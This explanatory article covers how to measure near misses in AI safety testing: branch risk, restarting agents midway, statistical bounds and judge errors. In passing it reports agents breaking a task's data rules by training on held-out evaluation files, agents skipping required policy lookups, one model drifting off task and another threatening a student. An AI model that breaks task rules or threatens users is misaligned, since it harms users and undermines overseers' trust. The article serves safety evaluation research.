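# Measuring how close an AI came to a harmful action

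## What it means for an AI to come close to harm

Near-miss measurement in AI safety tries to estimate how likely an AI system was to cause harm during a test, even if it caused none. In most safety tests, evaluators run the system a number of times and report how many runs contained a harmful action. To measure near misses, evaluators choose a point partway through a run, restart the system from that point many times, and count how often it goes on to do harm. The probability that it does harm from that point is called the point's branch risk. It is still unclear how to estimate branch risk and whether it predicts failures after release better than the plain count of passes and failures does.

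The method has a use only because today's AI systems do not do the same thing twice.

### Why the same prompt ends differently

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours more likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

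In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions changes the last digits of the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. After He's team rewrote the arithmetic so that server load no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts were identical.

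An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a command or an email. The environment (a file system, a mail server, a website) carries it out and returns a result, which is added to the text, and the model continues from there. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as the complete sequence of outputs, actions and responses, from the opening instructions to the last response. An intermediate state is the transcript up to some step, together with the condition of the environment at that step, including any files the agent has changed.

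Small differences between runs grow inside the loop. In one pair of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues examined, the same model worked on the same programming task at temperature 0, and its first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Other benchmarks show similar variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one of two equivalent runs at temperature 0 and failed in the other. One model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

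Rule-breaking varies from run to run, as competence does. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores. A single run of an agent would most likely have shown no violation.

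Whether a model refuses can also vary between responses to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt, and the two agreed 92.5% of the time. Even the majority verdict is a questionable measure of rare harm, because a prompt that the model refuses 19 times and answers once counts as refused.

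### What a pass/fail test leaves out

In a pass/fail safety test, the evaluators define a harmful event and run the system from the beginning n times. A judge (a person, a program or another model) labels each run harmful or harmless. The share of harmful runs estimates the failure rate p, which is the probability that a new run contains the event.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, object that this practice confuses the run an agent happened to produce with the runs it could produce. Their safety score is the probability that an agent stays safe in a given configuration, and they compute it by searching the possible runs. On 16 prompts where all four of their models had looked safe in a single temperature-0 run, Llama 3.1 70B had a mean safety score of 0.88. The remaining 0.12 shows that the model could still produce unsafe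 runs on some of these prompts, but it does not estimate how often they would occur in deployment, because the search steers towards unsafe branches.

A count of zero is the awkward case. Suppose every run fails independently with probability p. One run is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability drops to 5%; with any higher failure rate, so clean a record would turn up less than one time in twenty. Solving for it:

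(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

By the rule of three, 100 runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%. The exact formula, which *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to certify trained control programs, gives 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents broke the data rules in 3.2% of runs, so 100 clean runs would barely rule out a failure rate that high.

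Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no trial participant suffered, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a frequency assigned this way can be higher than the true one. The rule gives only an upper bound on p, and the true rate may be far below it, or zero.

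For common harms, a clean record is decent evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that 299 trials without a failure are enough to reject a failure rate of 1% at the 5% level, and AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has 520. But the evaluators must say how many trials they ran and what counted as one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited safety results that AI developers had reported as zero or nearly zero. Some lacked a denominator, and without one, a reported 0% does not even establish that there were no failures. In others, the denominator was the number of tasks, each attempted up to 30 times, and that number cannot simply be used as the number of trials in this calculation.

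Tests can easily miss rare harms. If a behaviour has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring per run, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it, and evaluators would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high. In a deployment of a million runs, the behaviour should occur about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is below one in 10,000. This gap in scale is realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. Because real queries differ in how dangerous they are, the paper gives each query i its own probability of failure, pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ).

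Pass/fail scoring also discards most of what happened in the clean runs. A run in which the agent never went near the danger and a run in which it turned back at the last step both count as a pass. Jones and colleagues recover some of this information for individual prompts by sampling the same prompt repeatedly to estimate its elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the behaviour. A single output either shows the behaviour or does not, but this probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Branch risk applies the same idea to a point partway through a run.

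### Four things called "close"

People use "came close to harm" in at least four senses, which an invented case helps distinguish. A manager asks an AI agent that handles a company's files and email to send the current price list to an outside supplier. The folder containing the price list also holds a spreadsheet of salaries. Company rules require the agent to open a file's clearance label before sending the file outside. The harmful event is the salary data leaving the company.

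**High branch risk.** The agent drafts the email and attaches the whole folder. It then reads the labels, finds the salary file marked as internal, removes it and sends only the price list. A pass/fail test scores this as a pass. The evaluators then use branching resampling, which means they restore the state just after the agent attached the folder and restart the model from there 200 times. They follow each continuation for up to 20 further steps, a limit called the horizon. In 60 of the 200 continuations, the agent sends the whole folder, including the salary file.

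The branch risk of a state s, written q(s), is the probability that a continuation from s contains the harmful event before the horizon. Here the estimate is 60/200, or 0.30, give or take about six percentage points. A near miss is a run that ended without the harmful event but passed through a state whose branch risk exceeded a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, this run is a near miss. The classification depends on the probability of harm, so it holds even though the agent followed the company's rule exactly in the actual run.

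In another run, a **process near miss**, the agent attaches only the price list and sends it without opening the label. The label would have cleared the file, so the outcome is correct. The term comes from *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of airline customer service. In its example, a customer asks to cancel a booking they say they made this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is right and the benchmark records a success. To find these cases, a program goes through every action that changed the database, lists the lookups the policy required beforehand, and searches the transcript for them or an equivalent. Across six models, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed the database were process near misses.

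In a process near miss, the system skips a required check and gets the correct outcome by luck. The branch risk may still have been negligible. If the evaluators restart the office agent just before it sends the price list, and it doesn't send the salaries in any of 200 continuations, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 1.5% on the branch risk. This run was a process near miss, but its branch risk was too low to count as a near miss at a threshold of 0.10. The run with the folder attached was a near miss by branch risk but not by process.

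In a **blocked attempt**, the system tries a harmful action and something outside it stops the action. This time the agent sends the email with the salary file attached, and the company's mail filter rejects it. The company installed the filter on purpose, but the model had no part in that, and the same email sent from an office without a filter would leak the file. The difference between a blocked attempt and a failure is therefore luck outside the model.

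Branch risk here depends on the filter. With a perfect filter, the probability that the salaries leak is zero even as the agent presses send, but without the filter it is close to one. Evaluators therefore have to say which environment they restarted and whether they define the harmful event as the leak or the attempt. They also need to count blocked attempts separately from process near misses. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which tests a method for keeping agents within company policy, counts process near misses only among completed actions, so it excludes blocked attempts. On its retail tasks, 59 of 170 completed changes lacked a required lookup.

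**Harm in the reasoning only.** Many models write out reasoning before they act. Suppose an agent writes that sending the whole folder would be quicker but would include the salaries, then checks the price list's label and sends that file alone. The harmful option appears only in the written reasoning. The agent skipped no check, and nothing outside it had to intervene. The remark may mean that harm was likely because the model was about to take the shortcut, or that it was unlikely because naming the danger is how the model avoids it. Restarting the run just after the remark would help to tell which.

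Published work uses the term "near miss" no more consistently than everyday speech does. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that hand work to one another, defines a near miss as a run in which a limit on the agents' authority is lost before it reaches the agent that acts, but no unauthorised action follows. Across forty combinations of team structure and model, lost limits and unauthorised actions were mildly anticorrelated, at −0.26. Rabinovich and colleagues likewise found no clear relation between a model's rate of process near misses and its rate of outright policy violations, though six models are too few to settle much. Neither group measured branch risk, so neither result counts against it, but both are a reason not to assume that everything called a near miss predicts failure. Branch risk does have a mathematical link to failure, because it equals the failure rate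 when it is measured at the start of a run with a horizon long enough to cover the whole run.

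## What probability theory says near misses can and cannot reveal

Branch risk can rise or fall during a single run, but across many fresh runs these changes cancel out and the average stays at its starting value, the failure rate p. Branching resampling therefore measures the same quantity as ordinary testing, but it can do so with less noise and can show where in a run the risk arises. The number of near misses it finds depends on how suddenly a model's behavior becomes harmful.

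### Why branch risk averages to the failure rate

Take an office agent that may leak a salary file, with simpler numbers than before. By its third step, the agent has attached the whole folder in 4% of runs. From that state it leaks the file in 10% of continuations, and from every other state it never does. The average branch risk after step three is

0.04 × 0.10 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.004.

The failure rate is also 0.4%, since the agent can leak the file only by first attaching the folder and then sending it.

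The same holds at any fixed step t. Each fresh run arrives at some state s after t steps, with branch risk q(s). Weighting each state's branch risk by how often runs arrive there, and adding up, gives the overall probability of harm:

Σ P(the state after t steps is s) × q(s) = p.

The average of q equals p exactly only if a run in which the harm has already happened counts as q = 1, a run that ended harmlessly before step t counts as 0, and the horizon reaches the end of the run. If evaluators follow continuations for only 20 steps and the harm often comes later, the average falls short of p.

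The states must also be on-policy, meaning that the model under test produced them in the setting of interest. Otherwise, the average can change substantially. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on competition mathematics, where the event of interest is a correct answer. Weaker models were given the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning, and as little as 20% of it let them solve problems they had previously failed to solve. Had they continued from their own openings, their average success rate would not have changed.

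A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains why the probability of any fixed event behaves this way as information comes in. *Just on Time* (2026) uses this property in proofs about language models that fill in masked words. Evaluators can also use it to check their measurements. If the average branch risk of fresh runs seems to rise between step 5 and step 10 by more than sampling noise, there is an error in the measurement. For example, the horizon may be too short, or the restored environment may differ from the original.

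The average stays at p even if evaluators stop each run at a different step, as long as their stopping rule uses only what has happened so far. They can stop the first time the agent attaches a file, for example, but not at the last step before the agent corrects itself, because identifying that step requires knowing what the agent did next.

### How many near misses to expect

A particular stopping rule limits how often runs can come close to harm. Evaluators stop each run the first time its branch risk reaches a level c, or at its end if that never happens. The average branch risk at the stop is p. Runs that reached c contribute at least c each. The others contribute nothing, because they all ended harmlessly: a harmful run has a branch risk of 1 by its end and so must have reached c. Therefore

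p ≥ c × P(a run reaches c), and so P(a run reaches c) ≤ p/c.

*The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) proves this bound for the live win probabilities that broadcasters publish during sports matches, which form a martingale if the forecasts are accurate. For an AI system with a failure rate of 0.1%, at most 1% of runs can ever reach a branch risk of 0.10.

If branch risk rises gradually, a run that reaches c has a branch risk of almost exactly c at that moment, and the bound is met. A share p/c of all runs reaches c, a share p goes on to harm, and the rest are near misses:

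p/c − p = p(1 − c)/c.

Dividing by p gives (1 − c)/c near misses for every harmful run. This ratio is 1 when c = 0.5, 9 when c = 0.1 and 99 when c = 0.01.

Aldous reaches the same ratio with bets on an election. A prediction market sells contracts that pay 100 if a given candidate wins, and every price starts low. A bettor buys one contract on each candidate whose price climbs to 10. One contract will pay 100. If prices are fair, the bettor's expected gain is zero, so on average ten candidates must reach 10, and nine of them lose. Aldous compared the theory with prices from the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. The theory predicted that five candidates would reach a price of 20, and five did. It also predicted that eight would reach 12.5, and ten did.

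Nine near misses per harm is an average, so evaluators can't use it to predict when the next harm will occur. If each run that reaches 0.10 has a 10% chance of ending in harm, the first such run may be harmful, but there is also a 12% chance that at least 20 near misses come first. The ratio also changes if evaluators count episodes within runs. *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) gives a formula for contests, which implies that the expected number of times risk rises to b and then falls back to a is (1 − b)/(b − a) per harm. With b = 0.10 and a = 0.05, that is 18 episodes per harm, twice the number of near-miss runs, because risk can rise and fall repeatedly within one run.

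The bound also gives a minimum value for p. If 1% of runs reach a true branch risk of 0.10, then p is at least 0.1%, even if no run has yet ended in harm. Near misses can therefore show that a system is dangerous before anyone has seen it fail. But some failures produce no near misses, so their absence doesn't establish that the system is safe.

### Gradual and sudden failures

If a model's branch risk stays near zero until a single token or action commits it to harm, and then jumps to 1, no run passes through an intermediate level. There are then no near misses to count, whatever the failure rate.

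Many failures will fall between this case and the gradual one. If r is the average branch risk of runs when they first reach c, the share of runs that reach c is p/r, and the number of near misses per harm is 1/r − 1. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner give an equivalent formula that corrects the gradual case for paths that overshoot c and for paths that reach it only when the outcome is revealed. The table shows the formula's results for four invented models, each with a failure rate of 0.1% and a near-miss threshold of 0.10.

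| How branch risk rises | Average risk on first reaching 0.10 | Runs that reach 0.10 | Near misses per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 0.10 | 1% | 9 |
| Half of harms gradually, half in one jump to 1 | 0.18 | 0.55% | 4.5 |
| In one jump to 0.5, then to 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.2% | 1 |
| In one jump to 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |

All four would fail equally often in deployment. An evaluator who ranked them by near misses would call the first the most dangerous and the last perfectly safe. Near-miss rates allow a fair comparison between models only if their failures develop in similar ways. The same problem arises when a developer compares two versions of one model. If training removes the hesitation before a harmful action but not the action itself, near misses disappear while p stays the same.

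Aldous and Shkolnikov assume that relevant information becomes known gradually. Language models often violate this assumption. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) collects cases in which a model's behaviour changed abruptly. In one, Anthropic's Claude switched from coding to browsing pictures of Yellowstone, and in another, Google's Gemini threatened a student who was using it to study. The paper calls the short stretch of output in which such behaviour is decided a critical window.

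Their theory treats a model's output as a mixture of modes, such as a safe one and a harmful one. If the two modes produce the same text up to some token but almost never the same text a few tokens later, those few tokens settle the outcome. When a model answers a harmful request, this can happen at the beginning, because a safe answer opens with a refusal. If each step gives only a little evidence about the mode, the window of tokens that settles the outcome is wider. In one of their examples, a model solves a problem by a random walk. Each step goes the right way with probability 0.5 + Δ in the model's strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in its weak mode. The window's width grows as 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes it about four times as wide.

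Measurements on reasoning models also show many jumps. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from successive points in the reasoning of six models and plotted how the probability of a correct answer changed. They looked at correct solutions to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that the model sometimes got wrong. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these solutions contained a sharp rise within a short stretch of text. In up to 20%, the probability stayed close to zero until very late, which they attribute almost entirely to lucky guesses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) instead cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. It also found sharp jumps whenever a model arrived at the correct answer.

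Neither study measured harm, and the comparison with agents is loose. An agent that must find a file, attach it and send it has several chances to stop, whereas solving a mathematics problem may depend on one idea. Still, the results give little reason to assume that risk rises gradually, so evaluators who want to use the nine-to-one ratio should measure how risk rises in their own setting.

Whether risk appears to jump also depends on how often evaluators estimate it. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner simulated accurate forecasts, then kept only every second report, every tenth, or fewer. The more reports they dropped, the more high peaks they missed. Similarly, an evaluator who estimates branch risk only after each completed action may see a jump where estimates made during the model's reasoning would show a climb. For events that are all or nothing, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*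 (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a proxy that varies smoothly and correlates with the event. For the office agent, this could be the number of restricted files it has opened. Splitting algorithms, which estimate a rare event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of likelier steps, also need such intermediate levels.

### What branching gains in precision

Suppose evaluators run the office agent 300 times and see no leak. Before starting, they chose a checkpoint: the moment the agent attaches the whole folder. Twelve runs reach it. The evaluators restart the agent 20 times from each of those 12 states, and 24 of the 240 continuations leak the salary file. They estimate

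p ≈ 12/300 × 24/240 = 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%.

The 300 clean runs alone would have told them only that p is probably below 1%.

For a rare event, the error matters in proportion to the estimate, which is why Dorman and colleagues judge their own estimates by relative error. An error of 0.1 percentage points is small if the failure rate is 5%, but it makes an estimate of 0.01% worthless. A share a, estimated from n independent trials, has a relative error of √((1 − a)/(na)). When an estimate is the product of two such shares, the squares of their relative errors approximately add:

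0.96/12 + 0.90/24 = 0.0800 + 0.0375 = 0.1175, and √0.1175 ≈ 34%.

The evaluators used 300 runs and 240 continuations. With 540 fresh runs instead, they would expect about two leaks, and the relative error would be √(0.996/2.16), or about 68%. They would need about 2,100 runs to reduce the error to 34% with fresh runs alone.

The gain comes from reusing the few runs that reach the checkpoint. In ordinary testing only 4% of runs reach it, and branching gets 20 observations of what happens next from each of those runs instead of one.

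Adding continuations soon stops helping. With 200 from each checkpoint, the second term falls to 0.00375, but the first remains 0.08 because there are still only 12 arrivals. The relative error is 29%, barely below the 30% for 2,700 fresh runs. Even with unlimited continuations, it would stay above 28%. With these numbers, the best way to use a fixed budget is to run about 15 continuations per checkpoint and use the rest for fresh runs to find more checkpoints.

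This comparison assumes that a continuation takes as many resources as a full run. It may take fewer, since the early steps are already done, or more, if the mail server and file system are hard to restore.

It also assumes that the checkpoints are similar, so that all 12 states have a branch risk of about 0.10. In the worst case, a leak is certain from one state in ten and impossible from the others. All 20 continuations from a state would then end the same way, and 19 of them would add no information. The relative error would be 91%, which is worse than the 68% from 540 fresh runs. Evaluators can check their data for such differences, because with a common risk of 0.10 each state should produce two leaks in 20 continuations, give or take about 1.3. If two states produced all 24 leaks, the evaluators should calculate the error from the differences between the 12 states rather than treat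 the 240 continuations as independent.

Finally, the estimate covers only harm that passes through the checkpoint. If the agent sometimes pastes the salaries into the body of an email without attaching anything, those leaks are not included in the 0.4%, though they would show up in fresh runs.

### Choosing branch points after seeing the outcome

The averaging identity does not hold when evaluators choose runs by their outcome. Every run in which the office agent leaked the file had passed through the folder state, so the average branch risk after step three is 10% for these runs, compared with 0.4% for all runs. Evaluators who branched only from harmful runs and used their average branch risk to estimate the failure rate p would overestimate it by a factor of 25.

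In general, a run with branch risk q enters the harmful group with probability q, so states with high risk are overrepresented there in proportion to their risk. The average branch risk among runs that ended in harm is

(average of q² over all runs) / p,

which is never less than p and exceeds it whenever states differ in risk. Choosing only harmless runs biases the estimate downwards. In the office example the effect is slight, from 0.40% to 0.36%, because nearly all runs are harmless anyway. The 300-run calculation avoids this bias, although all its runs were harmless, because the evaluators would have kept any harmful ones.

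Selecting runs by their outcome can also make a probability appear to build steadily. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among solutions that end correctly, the average probability of success never falls from one token to the next. They interpret this as the model accumulating evidence, but selecting the successful runs is enough to produce the pattern, since the average over all runs is flat. A collection of harmful transcripts would show risk building up in the same way, even if the model were no more likely to do harm at step 50 of a typical run than at step 1. Transcripts of real incidents are selected by outcome, so restarting a model from them can measure the branch risk of those states but not the failure rate.

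Choosing the step in hindsight causes a similar problem. In a November 2019 game, ESPN at one point put the Chicago Bulls' chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers at 96.9%, but the Bulls lost. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner point out that anyone who quotes this figure has picked the losing team and then searched its forecasts for the highest value. Such peaks are less remarkable than they sound. If forecasts are accurate and change gradually, and neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser will have had at least a 90% chance of winning at some point in about one game in nine. A high peak in a harmless AI run likewise needs to be compared with the peaks in other harmless runs.

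The first time a run reaches a level chosen in advance is a fair branch point and allows a direct test of the probabilities. When basketball teams in Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's data first reached a 95% chance of winning, the forecasts implied that they would lose 4.2% of the time, but they lost 6.5% of the time. Evaluators could check whether about a tenth of the original runs that reached a branch risk of 0.10 went on to do harm. This works only if the risk estimates are accurate, and estimates from a few continuations may not be.

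### The highest of many noisy estimates

Consider a run with 100 states, each with a true branch risk of 1%. Evaluators restart the model 20 times from every state and flag the run if any state shows a risk of 10% or more, which takes two harmful continuations out of 20. For one state, the probability of that is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.017.

The probability that at least one of the 100 states shows it is 1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. About four out of five such runs would look like near misses, although their risk never rose above 1%. Longer runs would be more likely to look like near misses simply because they have more states.

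Evaluators can correct for this by using the first set of continuations only to pick out a suspicious state, then discarding them and sampling new ones from that state. If the state's true risk is 1%, they should expect two harmful continuations in 200 new ones, and the chance of 20 or more is negligible.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimated branch risk from the first few tokens of answers to harmful prompts, and compared estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 128 continuations. The typical difference was 0.10 with eight continuations, 0.07 with 16 and 0.05 with 32. The paper settled on 16, which was reasonable for training a filter that stops a dangerous answer early, but estimating low risks takes far more continuations. At a true risk of 1%, 16 continuations will most likely contain no harmful one, and even 128 leave a relative error of 88%.

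### Judge errors at low rates

The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every run correctly. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.0001, and the judge catches all real harm but also flags one harmless run in 1,000. In a million runs, the judge will flag about 100 runs correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. About 91% of the flags will be false, and the measured failure rate will be 11 times the true one.

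Many judges wrongly flag safe responses far more often than that. Huang and colleagues compared four judges on responses that a public dataset had labelled safe or unsafe. A small judge they had trained for the task flagged 5.8% of the safe responses. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 39.2%, GPT-5 41.4% and DeepSeek-R1 49.0%. Part of that gap may come from stricter standards or from doubtful labels in the dataset. But even with a rate of 5.8%, a judge that checks 20 continuations from a perfectly safe state has about a 32% chance of flagging at least two of them, which would put the estimated branch risk at 10% or more.

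If evaluators know the judge's false-positive rate f and the share h of real harm that it catches, they can correct the measured rate m:

true rate = (m − f)/(h − f).

This works when harm is common. When harm is rare, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate f can exceed the failure rate being measured. For example, a false-positive rate of 5.8%, measured on 1,000 harmless responses, is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points, which is 70 times a failure rate of 0.01%.

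Branching reduces the problem because the judge reviews runs in which harm is more common. The office agent fails in 0.4% of fresh runs, so with a false-positive rate of 0.001, about a fifth of the judge's flags would be false. Among continuations from the folder state, where the risk is 10%, fewer than one flag in 100 would be false. The evaluators still need a reliable way to detect the checkpoint, but a program can do this by checking whether the agent attached a folder.

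People can also read every flagged transcript. In the million-run example, they would read about 1,100 to find the 100 real cases. This removes false positives but doesn't find the harmful runs that the judge missed. For rare events, misses distort the estimate much less than false positives do. A judge that misses a fifth of real harm makes the estimate a fifth too low, whereas one false flag per 1,000 harmless runs made it 11 times the true figure.

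## Experiments that restart a run midway and sample many continuations

To measure branch risk, evaluators must put a model back into a situation it has already been in. For plain text, a copy of the text is enough. For an agent, they also need a copy of everything the agent has changed, which is much harder to make. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the transcript and the environment after each step of a run.
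2. Choose branch points by a rule fixed before the run starts.
3. Restore a state and let the model continue under the settings it has in deployment.
4. Follow every continuation to the horizon.
5. Have the judge label each continuation harmful or harmless.
6. Divide the number of harmful continuations by the total to get q(s), and report it with an interval.

### Restoring the environment

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents partway through their work on real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They estimated the probability that the agent would still fix the bug. The steps for estimating the probability of harm are the same.

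Their method replays a run instead of saving it. A program opens a fresh container (an isolated copy of an operating system and its files), repeats the agent's recorded commands in order, and after each one compares the output and the changed files with the record. Any difference disqualifies the run, except those that should not matter, such as timestamps and temporary file names. For their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, 70 of 94 runs passed. The others had printed values that change every time. Leaving them out could bias the results, because an agent that works with live data will fail this test more often than one that only edits files.

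Replay works only where repeating a command does no damage. If the office agent has already emailed a supplier, evaluators can't undo that, and 200 continuations could send 200 more emails. Shen's team cut its containers off from the network. Evaluators of the office agent would need a simulated mail server, and they would then be measuring the branch risk with that server rather than the real one. If a language model simulates the server, its replies can differ between continuations or contradict what the server returned earlier in the run. The estimate then reflects variation in both the agent and the simulator.

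A simulator may not restore everything when it restarts a run. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that restarts robot-control models in a simulator, runs four continuations for each of up to three candidate actions, and picks the action most likely to finish the task safely. In paired replays, the conditions the researchers could observe matched, but this does not prove that the simulator's hidden variables matched too.

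An easy check is to branch at the start of a run, where the estimate should equal the rate in fresh runs. Shen's team did this for five runs, and all five estimates matched the fresh-run rates within sampling error. But the team had only eight fresh runs per task for comparison, so the check would detect only large errors.

### Choosing branch points

Shen's team restarted the agent eight times each at the start of the run, after every fifth step up to step 50, and after every tenth step beyond that. Where the success rates at two neighbouring points differed by at least 0.25, they also restarted it at the midpoint, and kept halving the gap until they had traced the drop to a single step. They then raised the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32. On average, they sampled 331 continuations per run.

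In 34 of 47 runs, adding continuations shrank the drop that had looked largest so much that another drop, estimated from fewer continuations, became the largest. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the effect appears here even though the researchers kept the original eight continuations in the total. If they had discarded those and drawn new ones, the drops would probably have shrunk more.

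Choosing where to branch by reading the transcript would take less compute, but it appears unreliable. Shen's team asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. The judges marked 95 different steps that the researchers could test by restarting the agent just before and just after. The probability of success did not drop at 64 of them. A person with a software background did little better, with no drop at five of ten steps. The two newest judges also found a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

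The judges tended to mark the step where a wrong idea appeared in writing or in the code, but the agent had often adopted the idea earlier, while it was still reading files. In one run, a routine file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. An evaluator who branched only at suspicious-looking steps would have missed this.

### Settings, hidden reasoning and the horizon

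Evaluators need to use the deployed sampling settings because small changes can alter the result. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 128 harmful prompts. They found one for 24% of the prompts under the model's default settings, and for more than 90% under another common rule for picking the next token.

Providers of closed models often do not let customers restart a model in the middle of an output, and may show only a summary of its reasoning. Evaluators can then restart the model only between actions, not at the moment when it was weighing an option. If the provider does not carry over the hidden reasoning from earlier steps, the model also resumes with less information than it had the first time, so the restored state differs from the original.

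The horizon, or step limit, can bias results in either direction. Shen's agents had 100 steps for each task, so a continuation from step 40 had 60 left. About 31% of the main model's continuations ran out of steps, and all of these counted as failures. For a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, 58% ran out, which made it hard to tell whether a continuation failed because of a mistake or because it had too few steps. When the researchers gave continuations from ten of the main model's runs a full 100 steps, the estimated moment of failure moved by more than three steps in four of those runs. The bias is reversed when measuring harm, because an agent that runs out of steps before it leaks a file counts as harmless.

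These experiments also need a rule for continuations that crash. Shen's team discarded and repeated 178 continuations in which a process had used too much memory or been killed for another reason. Most came from one task, where the natural but wrong fix puts the program into an endless loop. Discarding them removed failures from the count and made the agent look more successful on that task. A safety team that discards crashed continuations could likewise lose the cases in which the agent broke something.

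### The interval

For the interval, Shen's team used Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual standard error when counts are small. If h of K continuations are harmful, the 95% interval is

(h + z²/2 ± z√(h(K − h)/K + z²/4)) / (K + z²), with z = 1.96.

For the office agent's 60 harmful continuations out of 200, it runs from 24% to 37%.

Wilson's formula gives a slightly low upper limit on the risk when no continuation is harmful. For 0 harmful continuations out of 24, its one-sided upper limit (z = 1.645) is 10%, while the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives 12%. The exact limit is safer for low risks.

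### Do agents fail suddenly or gradually?

The number of near misses to expect for every harm depends on whether risk rises gradually or jumps. Shen's results are among the few that address this for agents. In Shen's study, a failure counted as a cliff if a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in success probability, and as an erosion otherwise. Of the main model's 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The weaker model had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. On artificial data with known answers, the method classified 92% of cases correctly.

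So most of these failures built up over several steps. The largest drop typically came early, a little over a quarter of the way through the run, and in 35 of 47 cases it came at or before the agent's first change to the code.

These figures do not give a near-miss rate, because the researchers restarted only runs that had failed. To count near misses, they would also have had to restart successful runs and look for moments when success had become unlikely. They also fitted curves that could only fall, so the curves cannot show recoveries. They used only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of 150 tasks. Serious harms are far rarer than failures on these tasks, and a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 may not build up in the same way as one with a probability of one in two.

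### Restarting text at every token

With reasoning text, researchers can afford many more branch points. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, analysed GPT-3.5's answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks, mostly reasoning problems. At each token of an answer, they listed the alternatives to which the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the results by the probabilities of the tokens. For branch risk, the same calculation would be

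q(s) = Σ P(next token is w) × q(s followed by w).

The model reports the first factor exactly, so only the second needs sampling. Even so, one answer took about a million tokens.

The share of answers in which the likely outcome changed abruptly ranged from 0% on a task about coin flips to 63% on a task about joining the last letters of names. For one question, the model had to identify an actress by her date of birth. The correct name remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, almost every continuation gave the wrong answer. In another answer, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

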